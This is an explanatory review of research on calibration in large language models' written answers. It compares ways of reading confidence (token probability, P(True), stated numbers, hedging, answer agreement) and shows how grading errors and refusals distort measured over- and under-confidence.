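# Over-confidence and under-confidence in recent large language models: evidence from generative question answering

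## What over-confidence and under-confidence mean for a model that writes its answers

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using statistical patterns from a very large body of writing. Many people now ask these models factual questions, and the models give wrong answers in much the same fluent tone as right ones. It can help to give each answer a *confidence*, a number between 0 and 1 that a reader can take as the probability that the answer is correct. The model can write this number itself, or researchers can compute it from the model's outputs. A model is over-confident on a set of questions when its average confidence is higher than the share of them it gets right, and under-confident when it is lower.

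*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and the reference answer is Michio Sugeno. Suppose a model gives an answer with a confidence of 80%. It might write "Michio Sugeno", which is right, or "Hiroshi Inose", which is wrong. Neither result would show that 80% was too low or too high, because a confidence of 80% allows for one wrong answer in five. A single answer can refute only a confidence of exactly 0% or 100%.

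Suppose a model gives 80% confidence in its answer to each of a hundred different questions. If about 80 of the answers are right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If only 50 are right, the model is over-confident by 30 percentage points, and if 95 are right, it is under-confident by 15. Even for a model whose 80% is exactly right, chance will typically move the count about four answers above or below 80. A count of 77 could therefore easily be due to chance, while 50 is very strong evidence of over-confidence.

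### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

*Calibration* is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write C for the confidence and Z for the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A model is perfectly calibrated if Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C. This means that 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are correct, and likewise at every other confidence level the model uses.

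Over-confidence and under-confidence are coarser notions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use a definition from psychology, mean confidence minus mean accuracy over a whole set of questions. This *signed gap* is positive for over-confidence and negative for under-confidence. Across eleven models and a mostly multiple-choice collection of tests, mean confidence was 88% and mean accuracy was 79%, a gap of +9 points.

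A gap of zero between average confidence and average accuracy does not guarantee calibration. A model might give 90% confidence on half of its answers and 50% on the other half, and be right 70% of the time on both. Its gap would be zero, but its confidence would be 20 points too high on the first half and 20 points too low on the second. The gap also depends on the questions as much as on the model, so a claim that a model is over-confident is incomplete unless it specifies what the model was asked.

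Calibration is separate from accuracy, so a weak model can be better calibrated than a strong one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are right.

Calibration does not measure *discrimination*, the degree to which confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, whatever the absolute level. A model that is right 30% of the time and always gives a confidence of 30% is calibrated but has no discrimination. Its confidence is useless for picking out the correct answers because every answer gets the same number.

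In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 work through arithmetic word problems step by step and then state its confidence. It got 93.6% of them right and stated 100% confidence in every answer. The average error in confidence was only 6.4 points, which looks excellent, but the confidence gave no information about which answers were wrong.

A model can also discriminate perfectly between correct and incorrect answers and still be badly calibrated. If it gives 99% on all its correct answers and 95% on all its incorrect ones, and half of its answers are wrong, it is over-confident by 47 points. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider the ability to rank answers less useful than calibration once a model is in use, which is debatable. Someone weighing the consequences of a mistake needs an accurate confidence figure, but someone with time to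 check only ten answers out of a hundred needs to know which ten to check, and the constant 30% can't help them choose.

### Written answers and multiple choice

In *generative question answering*, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from listed options. The Rosenblatt Award question exists in both forms because Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) turned part of SimpleQA into a four-option test for *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. The options in their version are Toshiyuki Yamasaki, Michio Sugeno, Yoshio Ikebe and Hiroshi Inose.

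The options change how confident a model should be. A model with no knowledge of the award still has a 25% chance of being right on the four-option version, and partial knowledge can raise that chance by ruling out a name or two. When it has to write a name unaided, a blind guess is almost never right. The confidence of a model that is guessing blindly should match its chance of being right, so a habit of answering "80%" makes it more overconfident when there are no options.

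*CritiCal* (2025) reports a difference between the formats that may have the same origin. On multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence in its specific answer was better calibrated than its uncertainty about the question as a whole, and the reverse held on open-ended questions. The proposed explanation is that a short list of options allows elimination. This is plausible, but the comparison alone does not establish it.

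The list also makes confidence easier to measure, because the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters of the four options serve as its confidence in the four answers. Confidence in a written answer is harder to measure because the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Both are correct, and the model's probability splits between them, so the probability of either string understates how likely the model is to name the right man. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) develops one remedy, which is to draw several answers to the same question and group them by meaning.

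Grouping answers by meaning does not remove the problem when a question has several different correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a request for an over-the-counter headache drug. Eighteen of twenty sampled answers are correct, but six name acetaminophen and twelve name ibuprofen. Measuring confidence as the share of samples that give the same answer assigns acetaminophen only 0.3, even though it is correct.

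When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell markedly. Even their largest model chose the new option too rarely. Good calibration on an ordinary multiple-choice test may therefore come partly from comparing the listed options, which is easier than judging one answer on its own.

Finally, a model that writes freely can decline to answer. Wei and colleagues grade each SimpleQA response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Among the models they tested in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet left 35.0% of the questions unattempted, while OpenAI's GPT-4o left only 1.0%. GPT-4o was more accurate over all questions (38.2% against 28.9%), but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more accurate over the questions each model attempted (44.5% against 38.0%). The accuracy to compare with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's confidence therefore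 differs by more than 15 points depending on whether unattempted questions are counted.

Much of the research on confidence uses multiple-choice tests because they are far easier to score. Findings from these tests need a separate check before anyone applies them to written answers.

### Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning models

Developers train a language model in stages, and its confidence differs after each. In the first stage, they train it to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of documents. This produces a *base model*, which continues text and answers a question only when an answer is a likely continuation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes training GPT-4 this way and then training it further on human feedback.

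Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the later stages of training in detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good responses to users' requests, then trained the base model GPT-3 to imitate those examples. Training a model to follow instructions and converse in this way is called *instruction tuning*.

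The next step was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. The contractors ranked alternative responses to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict those rankings. The researchers then adjusted the first model so that its responses scored higher with the reward model. In this report, an *instruction-tuned model* is one that has had either kind of further training.

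Next-token prediction rewards a model for assigning probabilities that match how often each continuation occurs in text, while RLHF rewards the response that people prefer and so encourages the model to concentrate probability on it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found worse calibration after instruction tuning in all six open models they tested on multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that such training can also damage the calibration of open-ended answers.

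*Reasoning models* write out their working at length before they answer. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer, for instance on mathematics problems whose results a program can check. When a researcher asks such a model for its confidence, the model writes the working first, then the answer, then a number stating its confidence.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than non-reasoning ones. Calibration can still be poor, however. On mathematics problems with written answers, Wang, Luo and colleagues found that three small open models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B) gave a confidence below 0.5 on fewer than 5% of responses, and that their confidence clustered at a few high values even when the answer was wrong.

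### History: 2022 to 2024

The early papers are worth knowing because later work keeps returning to them, but the models in them are long out of date.

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, worked mainly with base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the large models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. For written answers, the researchers introduced a measure called P(True). The model writes an answer and is then asked whether that answer is true or false, and the probability it gives to "true" is used as its confidence. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%. With twenty examples it became reasonably calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were much more likely to be right than the average answer.

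By 2023 the most widely used models were commercial chat systems that had been trained with RLHF and often did not provide their token probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) instead asked models to state a probability, or a phrase such as "highly likely", for their written answers to three sets of factual questions. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities differed from its accuracy by 2.4 points on average, compared with 7.8 points for confidence estimated from how often ten repeated answers agreed. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, asking reduced the error only from 44.5 to 35.0 points, which is still large.

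Xiong and colleagues, whose paper first appeared a month later (though it is often cited as 2024), reached a more negative conclusion. They tested five models, including GPT-4, on arithmetic, commonsense, law and other tasks, some with written answers and some multiple choice. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and their accuracy was often far lower. GPT-4 did best, but even its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only a little better than chance.

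The two papers conflict less than their tones suggest. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence works better than the alternatives, mostly on factual recall. Xiong and colleagues used harder and more varied tasks and asked whether stated confidence is good enough to trust.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* included calibration results, but developers have published little on calibration since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine newer model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them, though they describe this as an illustration and not a full survey. The lack of published figures helps explain why the evidence comes largely from outside researchers, who often work with smaller or older models.

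### Both errors in the same model

Work up to 2024 suggested that chat models are generally over-confident, but more recent results are more mixed. In multiple-choice tests by Michael and colleagues, models were over-confident on logic problems from a law-school entrance exam, but all but the smallest were under-confident on science trivia, which was easy for them. Kumaran and colleagues, also using multiple choice, found that Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview were biased toward keeping an answer they had already given, but lost too much confidence in it when told in the prompt that another model disagreed.

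A model can appear over-confident or under-confident on the same written answers, depending on how researchers measure its confidence. Wang, Ni and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta, factual questions with six acceptable answers each, and it got 61.7% of them right. Its stated confidence averaged 92.3%, about 31 points too high. The agreement among its repeated answers averaged 35.9%, about 26 points too low. Part of this shortfall arises because, as in the headache-drug example, a model that knows six right answers will not keep repeating one of them.

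## How confidence is read from a written answer

Researchers have five main ways to estimate a model's confidence in a written answer, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

In an example with invented numbers, an imaginary model answers the question about the 2010 Rosenblatt Award with "Michio Sugeno", which is correct. If the model were asked many times, 70% of its answers would name Sugeno (39% as the bare name and 31% in other wording, such as "The award went to Michio Sugeno"), and 30% would name someone else.

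### Token probability

Before a model writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. The *token probability* of a whole answer is the product of these probabilities over the tokens in the answer. For an answer y of n tokens to a question x:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If "Michio Sugeno" has four tokens, with probabilities 0.50, 0.98, 0.80 and 0.99, their product is 0.39. Calculating this takes almost no computation, provided the developer gives access to the token probabilities.

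But 0.39 is the probability of that exact string, and, as in the George Washington example, other wordings of the answer also get some of the probability. The first token gets only 0.50 partly because the model might have started with "The" instead. If the model is right on 70% of questions like this one, a researcher who reads 0.39 as its confidence will find it under-confident by 31 points, entirely because of the measure.

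Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, show the effect with Whisper, a speech model that can transcribe and translate. A recording has one correct transcription, and when Whisper transcribed, most of the tokens it chose had probabilities close to 1. When it translated, several continuations were often acceptable, and the probabilities were lower and more spread out. At one point in a translation from Vietnamese, most of the probability was split between a comma, "like" and "such as", all of which were acceptable.

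To fix this, they sort the candidate tokens by probability at each step, look for a sharp drop, and assign the chosen token the combined probability of all the tokens above the drop. This raised the correlation between score and output quality from 0.09 to 0.29, averaged over translation, summarization and mathematics questions.

The remedy has a weakness on short factual answers, because the leading tokens may begin different answers and not just different wordings of the same one. If "Mich" and "Hir" (for Hiroshi Inose) are both above the drop, adding their probabilities hides the model's doubt about which answer is right. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested the remedy on open-ended questions with 11 models. They report expected calibration error (ECE), the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar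 confidence. Compared with ordinary token probability, the remedy raised ECE from 8 to 18 points on science questions (SciQ) and from 39 to 58 on a harder factual set (PopQA), although it was slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

Multiplying token probabilities also gives long answers low scores. A hundred-token answer whose tokens each have a probability of 0.95 has a total probability of 0.6%. *Length normalization* corrects for this by taking the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens, which gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. "Michio Sugeno" then scores 0.79.

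The normalized score is hard to interpret as a chance of being correct. Suppose the four tokens of "Hiroshi Inose" have probabilities 0.10, 0.99, 0.60 and 0.99. The model would write this full name only 6% of the time, but its normalized score is 0.49 because the second half of each name is easy to predict from the first. The scores for the two men add up to 1.28, but their chances of being correct can't add up to more than 1, since at most one of them is the right answer.

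*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) rescaled the log-probabilities across a whole test set to run from 0 to 1. The rescaled values are fine for ranking answers but are of little use for measuring over-confidence, because the average confidence then depends on the rescaling.

### P(True)

P(True) measures confidence by asking the model whether its own answer is true. The prompt in *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) contains the question, the answer and other answers the model has given, which are labelled "brainstormed ideas". The model then has to reply "a" (true) or "b" (false). P(True) is the probability of "a" divided by the combined probability of "a" and "b". For example, if a model assigns 0.60 to "a", 0.20 to "b" and the rest to other tokens, P(True) is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

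P(True) avoids most of the wording problem, because the model judges a given answer and does not have to reproduce it. But it still depends on whether the probabilities of the options "a" and "b" carry some information. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one option, whatever the question. In their tests on long scientific answers, many models had a P(True) near 1 whether the answer was right or wrong.

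*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses the name P(True) for a number that the model wrote in a second step, after it had answered, because the researchers had no access to token probabilities. On 99 trivia questions with written answers, this number averaged 77.6% for DeepSeek Flash, which got 90.9% right. The model was under-confident by 13 points on this measure, but the result isn't evidence about P(True) in the original sense, which uses token probabilities.

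### Stated numbers

Verbalized confidence needs only the text that a model writes. Researchers ask the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess is correct, and the model writes, say, "Michio Sugeno" and "0.95". Some ask for both at once, and others ask for the probability after the model has answered.

The model generates the number as ordinary text, and nothing in the procedure forces the number to match how often the model would give that answer. Models also tend to repeat a few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on three datasets and found that each model's three favourite values made up between 78.2% and 92.1% of its responses on the usual scale. The imaginary model's 0.95 may therefore reflect its habits more than its confidence about Sugeno. A scale from 0 to 20 gave more informative confidence than one from 0 to 100, but models still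 preferred round numbers, even on scales with odd endpoints.

A single confidence number is hard to interpret for a long answer, because some of the answer's claims may be right and others wrong. One option is to ask for a number with every claim. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and checked them against Wikipedia. Mean confidence was 92% on the 83 claims that the articles supported and 83% on the five that they contradicted. That is high confidence for false claims, though five errors are too few for a firm estimate.

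### Hedging words

People more often express doubt in words, and a model can do the same: "I think it was Michio Sugeno." Someone then has to convert the words into a number to use them as a confidence. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to hedge when uncertain and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain each response sounded from 0 to 1. In the examples they gave it, an answer that begins "I think" scores 0.8 and one that begins "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" scores 0.6. By that standard, the imaginary model's confidence is 0.8.

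The result therefore depends on the judge as well as the model. Tao and colleagues tested the judge on made-up sentences in which someone believes it is "very likely" or "doubtful" that, for example, a restaurant takes reservations. The judge gave higher numbers to more confident words. This confirms that it ranks the words sensibly, but not that a model that writes "very likely" is right as often as the judge's number implies.

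### Semantic confidence

*Semantic confidence* is the share of answers that have the same meaning when a model is asked the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If seven of the imaginary model's ten answers name Sugeno, in several wordings, two name Hiroshi Inose and one names Toshiyuki Yamasaki, its semantic confidence in Sugeno is 0.7. This estimates the total token probability of all the wordings that name him, the 0.39 for the bare name plus the 0.31 for the others.

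The main drawback is that the model has to answer many times. Small samples are also noisy. If the long-run share is 70%, the share in a sample of ten answers will typically be about 14 points away from it.

The researcher also needs a rule for deciding which answers agree. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, another language model reduces each response to a short standard answer, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* counts a sampled answer as agreeing unless a classifier finds that it contradicts the answer being tested. That rule favours vague answers. For example, "a Japanese engineer" contradicts none of the names above, so it could score 1.0.

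Hobelsberger and colleagues measure confidence as the average similarity across all pairs of answers. The ten answers about the award form 45 pairs, and only 22 of those pairs agree, so the confidence is 0.49 as an average over pairs, compared with 0.70 as a share. For written trivia answers from a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, this method gave an average confidence of 38%, while 51% of the answers were right. At least some of that apparent under-confidence probably comes from averaging over pairs.

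A model can also make the same mistake every time. Meyer and colleagues sampled three extra answers to each trivia question. For four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors, all three extra answers repeated the error. The same happened with two of the eight errors made by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. Repeated answers come from one model, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent people.

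### How the signals compare

The imaginary model's confidence in one correct answer ranges from 0.39 to 0.95, depending on the signal. Finding out which signal is best calibrated takes many questions. The table gives ECE in percentage points (lower is better). Only figures in the same row are comparable, because the rows differ in models, questions and grading. *ECUASₙ* (2026) proposes new ways to score confidence, and its figures in the table come from 455 questions with human grading.

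| Source | Questions and models | Token probability | P(True) | Stated number | Hedging words | Agreement of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | SciQ, written answers; mean of 11 models | 8 | 15 | 15 | – | – |
| Xia and colleagues | PopQA, written answers; mean of 11 models | 39 | 33 | 61 | – | – |
| *ECUASₙ* | TriviaQA, written answers; Qwen3.5 9B | 16 | 11 | 20 | – | – |
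| Hobelsberger and colleagues | TriviaQA, written answers; Llama 3.2 3B | 15 (rescaled) | – | 31 | – | 13 |
| Meyer and colleagues | TriviaQA, written answers; DeepSeek Flash | – | – | 3 | – | 6 |
| Meyer and colleagues | TriviaQA, written answers; Claude Sonnet 5 | – | – | 5 | – | 14 |
| Tao and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, multiple choice; Qwen3-32B | 15 | – | 23 | 22 | 8 |

No confidence signal is best in every case. Stated numbers do badly in most rows, but they do best with the two models that Meyer and colleagues tested. This is partly because those models got more than 90% of the questions right, which makes high numbers look good. But a right answer also had a higher number than a wrong one about 95% of the time, compared with about 78% for agreement among repeated answers. The result is promising but tentative, because the two models made so few errors.

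The best signal for ranking answers may not be the best calibrated one. On the trivia questions in *ECUASₙ*, P(True) had the lowest ECE for Qwen3.5 9B, but token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one 92% of the time, compared with 89% for P(True) and 76% for the model's stated confidence.

Müller and colleagues ran the largest comparison on long answers. They collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from 12 open instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and applied four methods to the same responses. The methods were a stated number, P(True), agreement among ten responses, and a refined form of token probability that is meant to count only differences in meaning. Average response length ranged from 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on graduate-level science.

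Only agreement was well calibrated. The refined token probability fell to almost zero on every long answer, because it still multiplies many numbers below 1. The confidence scores that models stated were mostly high. They showed no relation to accuracy in the instruction-tuned models and did slightly better in some reasoning models, notably OpenAI's gpt-oss. P(True) also failed, for the reason already given. Müller and colleagues warn that ECE alone can hide this kind of failure.

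It is less clear how far the good result for agreement extends to ordinary written answers. Most of the questions came from multiple-choice tests. The models wrote out their reasoning, but they ended by judging a single option correct or incorrect, so ten responses could differ only in that verdict. The arithmetic questions had free numerical answers, which are also easy to group. An open question can have many wrong answers, and it is harder to decide which ones match.

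*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, measuring confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. Only base models were reliably calibrated, and only when they answered in a word or a sentence without reasoning step by step. Müller and colleagues, by contrast, found good calibration in instruction-tuned models that reasoned at length. The scoring may explain part of the conflict. Müller and colleagues score each method by the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which would be perfect even if confidence were 20 points too high throughout. But their calibration plots also support their conclusion, so the scoring can't be the full explanation. I would treat the calibration of agreement as an open question for written factual answers from instruction-tuned models.

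The best evidence for using hedging words to measure confidence comes from Tao and colleagues, who compared 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. They took the token probability, the stated confidence number and the hedging from the same response, and removed the number before the judge saw the text. On average, hedging words were better calibrated than stated numbers or token probabilities, and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

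Results varied a lot between models around this average. Stating confidence in words instead of numbers helped weak models most. For Google's small Gemma 2B, ECE was 77 points with numbers and 46 with words. For GPT-4.1 the two were nearly equal (18 and 17), and token probability was much better than either, at 7. DeepSeek's reasoning model did better with numbers (6) than with words (9).

Small models often ignored the instructions, and the judge gave those responses low confidence. Many of them were wrong anyway, so some of the advantage in weak models has little to do with hedging. The comparison also leaves out the 17% of responses from which the researchers could not extract an answer or a confidence. When Tao and colleagues added repeated sampling for seven Qwen3 models, agreement among the samples had a lower ECE than words in all seven. This study is not enough to conclude that words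 beat numbers for written answers.

### Sensitivity to prompts and wording

A confidence figure also depends on seemingly minor details of how it is measured. Meyer and colleagues kept each trivia answer fixed and asked for confidence again in two other ways. One prompt asked for the probability of being correct on a scale from 0 to 100, and the other asked for the probability of being incorrect, which they subtracted from 1. The figures moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so a program that accepts answers above that threshold would have treated them differently.

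Token probability has a less visible version of this problem. Researchers can compute an answer's probability after any text, including text that did not produce it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) did this for all 20 combinations of five open instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions with written answers. They kept each answer and its grade fixed and computed the answer's length-normalized token probability in different contexts.

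The same answers had an average score of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The models looked under-confident in 18 of the 20 combinations with the bare question, and over-confident in all 20 with the original prompt.

Changing where the token score was read also changed how well it ranked answers. The chance that a right answer had a higher token score than a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%, while the same measure for stated numbers stayed at 70%. A researcher could therefore conclude that stated numbers beat token probabilities, or the reverse, depending on this choice. Such choices may explain some of the disagreement in the literature.

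Moving the label "Answer:" from the end of the user's message to the start of the model's reply made little difference. Most of the change came from telling the model to give only a short guess. A likely reason is the wording problem again. A chat model tends to answer a plain question with a full sentence, so it is unlikely to begin with a bare name unless the instruction rules out most of the alternatives. Anyone who sets a threshold on token probability needs to set it with the same prompt they will use later.

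Stated confidence also varies with an answer's wording, including differences that don't affect whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang gave the models answers to rate. On trivia questions with several accepted spellings, the models gave the reference spelling 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative, though both were correct. Across all four sets, they gave the reference answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model.

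Xia and colleagues tested the same weakness more systematically. They reworded the instruction in ten ways that kept its meaning, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and found that stated confidence changed by only 1 or 2 points on average. This is compatible with the larger shifts that Meyer and colleagues saw, because those came from rephrasing the request for confidence itself.

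This stability is less reassuring than it sounds, because stated confidence also changes little when the meaning of the answer changes. Xia and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and measured how much more the confidence differed between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. For stated numbers, the extra difference was 3 points on SciQ and 7 on PopQA, compared with 17 and 20 for token probability and 18 and 25 for P(True). For example, a model that writes 0.95 next to "Michio Sugeno" might well write 0.9 next to a different answer, "Hiroshi Inose".

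Ordinary tests can miss that a confidence score ignores the answer. In a simulation, Xia and colleagues built a score based only on how hard each question was. Its ECE was 1 point, and it separated right answers from wrong ones 83% of the time, because right answers are more common on easy questions. Such a score would help a user decide which questions to trust the model with, but not which of two answers to the same question to choose.

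## How answers are graded and miscalibration is scored

Researchers must decide which of a model's answers are right before they can compare its confidence with its accuracy. A careless or overly strict grader can make a well-calibrated model look badly over-confident.

### Exact matching, human graders and model graders

The simplest grading method, exact matching, accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer. It costs almost nothing and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "The award went to Michio Sugeno" when the reference is "Michio Sugeno". Overlap measures such as ROUGE-L are less strict. They score how much wording two texts share, and the researcher chooses the score above which an answer counts as correct. Human graders recognise paraphrases but are slow and expensive. A *model grader* is a language model that is given the question, the reference answer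 and the new answer, and outputs "correct" or "incorrect".

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* includes a survey of 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, published between 2020 and 2026. Model graders were the most common (26 papers), followed by overlap measures (19) and exact or near-exact matching (14). Six papers used human grading. Of the 61 papers with an automatic grader, 14 checked it against human judgments.

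The same paper tests automatic graders on trivia answers from Llama 3.1 8B. It rates them by F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the grader accepts. Exact matching had an F1 below 0.3, which the paper labels bad. If every answer it accepted was right, it rejected more than four-fifths of the right ones. Model graders did well. ROUGE-L also did well with a cut-off of 0.1, but was mediocre with a cut-off of 0.3.

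Human graders don't agree perfectly either. Two people who graded the same trivia answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On deliberately ambiguous questions, kappa was 0.75.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, used GPT-4o to grade SimpleQA answers and found that it agreed with human graders on all 200 answers they checked. That is reassuring, but a grader with an error rate of about 1.5% could still agree on all 200. SimpleQA answers are also easy to grade because the reference answers are short.

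*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) reports that the same model grader can reach different verdicts when the wording of its instructions changes. Some test questions are also faulty, such as the paper's example "Who became Prime Minister of Canada in November last year?", whose answer depends on when someone asks it.

### How grading errors distort the result

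Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If a grader rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts none of the wrong ones, it marks 720 answers correct, and the model appears over-confident by 8 percentage points. If the grader rejects 25% of the right answers, the model appears over-confident by 20 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula. Let θ be the true accuracy, q₁ the probability that the grader accepts a right answer and q₀ the probability that it rejects a wrong one. Then, on average:

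measured accuracy = q₁ × θ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − θ)

Wrongly rejected answers matter most on easy questions, where there are more right answers to reject. Wrongly accepted answers make a model look under-confident, and they matter most on hard questions.

Lee and colleagues give the example of a grader that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. With this grader, a true accuracy of 30% would be measured as 48%, and a true accuracy of 90% as 84%. A perfectly calibrated model would then look under-confident by 18 points on the hard questions and over-confident by 6 points on the easy ones. This is the reverse of the hard-easy effect, so a grader with the same error rates on all questions tends to hide it.

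If q₁ and q₀ are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true accuracy:

θ = (measured accuracy + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With the grader that rejects 10% of right answers, this gives 0.72 / 0.9 = 0.80. Researchers have to estimate q₁ and q₀ from answers that people have also graded. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 such answers are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 points. This method corrects average accuracy and therefore the signed gap, but correcting ECE would require separate error rates for each level of confidence.

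Grading errors also distort discrimination. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors unrelated to a confidence measure add noise and at worst pull its score toward chance, without favouring one measure over another. Errors related to the measure do favour some measures over others.

Santilli and colleagues' main example of a bias that affects both confidence scores and grades is answer length. Token probability falls as an answer gets longer, and a common version of ROUGE-L also gives long answers lower scores. Length alone looked competitive with other signals of correctness when answers were graded with overlap measures, but it ranked last when language models graded them. Santilli and colleagues also had four people grade each of 450 answers, and the model graders agreed with these human grades more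 closely than the other grading methods did.

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* reports that a grader that agrees well with people can still give misleading results. With human grading, Llama 3.1 8B's stated confidence was higher for a right trivia answer than for a wrong one 92% of the time, the best result among seven measures. This fell to 81% on average with the better automatic graders and to 70% with mediocre ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, bad graders raised the worst measure from 67% to 96%. These figures come from only 100 questions per model, but the changes are large.

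### Refusals, hedges and unreadable replies

Some replies contain no answer to grade, or no confidence to compare with the grade. Researchers often drop these replies, which changes the set of questions being scored.

Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers the other 70 with an average confidence of 60%, getting 35 right. If the researcher drops the refusals, accuracy is 50% and the model is over-confident by 10 points. If the refusals count as wrong but are left out of the average confidence, accuracy falls to 35% and the over-confidence rises to 25 points. If each refusal counts as wrong with zero confidence, accuracy is still 35% but average confidence falls to 42%, so the over-confidence is 7 points.

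The 10-point figure best describes the answers a user would see. But it is a poor basis for comparing this model with one that answers all 100 questions, because the second model also attempted the 30 that the first refused.

Wu and colleagues' grader could reply only "correct" or "incorrect", with no category for questions not attempted, so "I don't know" presumably counts as incorrect. A stated confidence of 0 would match that grade, but 0.9 would make the model look severely over-confident, even if the 0.9 referred to the model's not knowing the answer.

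Hedged answers raise a similar problem. A researcher who treats "It may have been Michio Sugeno, but I'm not certain" as a refusal removes a right answer that probably had low confidence. Dropping such answers hides over-confidence if they are right less often than their confidence implies, and under-confidence if they are right more often.

A model can give many replies that can't be graded. Müller, Popovič and colleagues gave models 25,316 multiple-choice questions in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (2026), an earlier version of their study of long answers. The reasoning model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking at first gave no usable answer to 6,242 of them, partly because it reached its token limit while still reasoning. Raising the limit from 4,096 to 10,240 tokens and forcing the model to finish with one of the four letters reduced this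 to 58.

Those missing answers were probably mostly to hard questions, which take the model more tokens to answer. In another part of the study, the same model wrote an average of 6,827 tokens on graduate-level science questions and 1,887 on a general academic test. Dropping the replies cut off by the token limit therefore makes the model look more accurate than it is.

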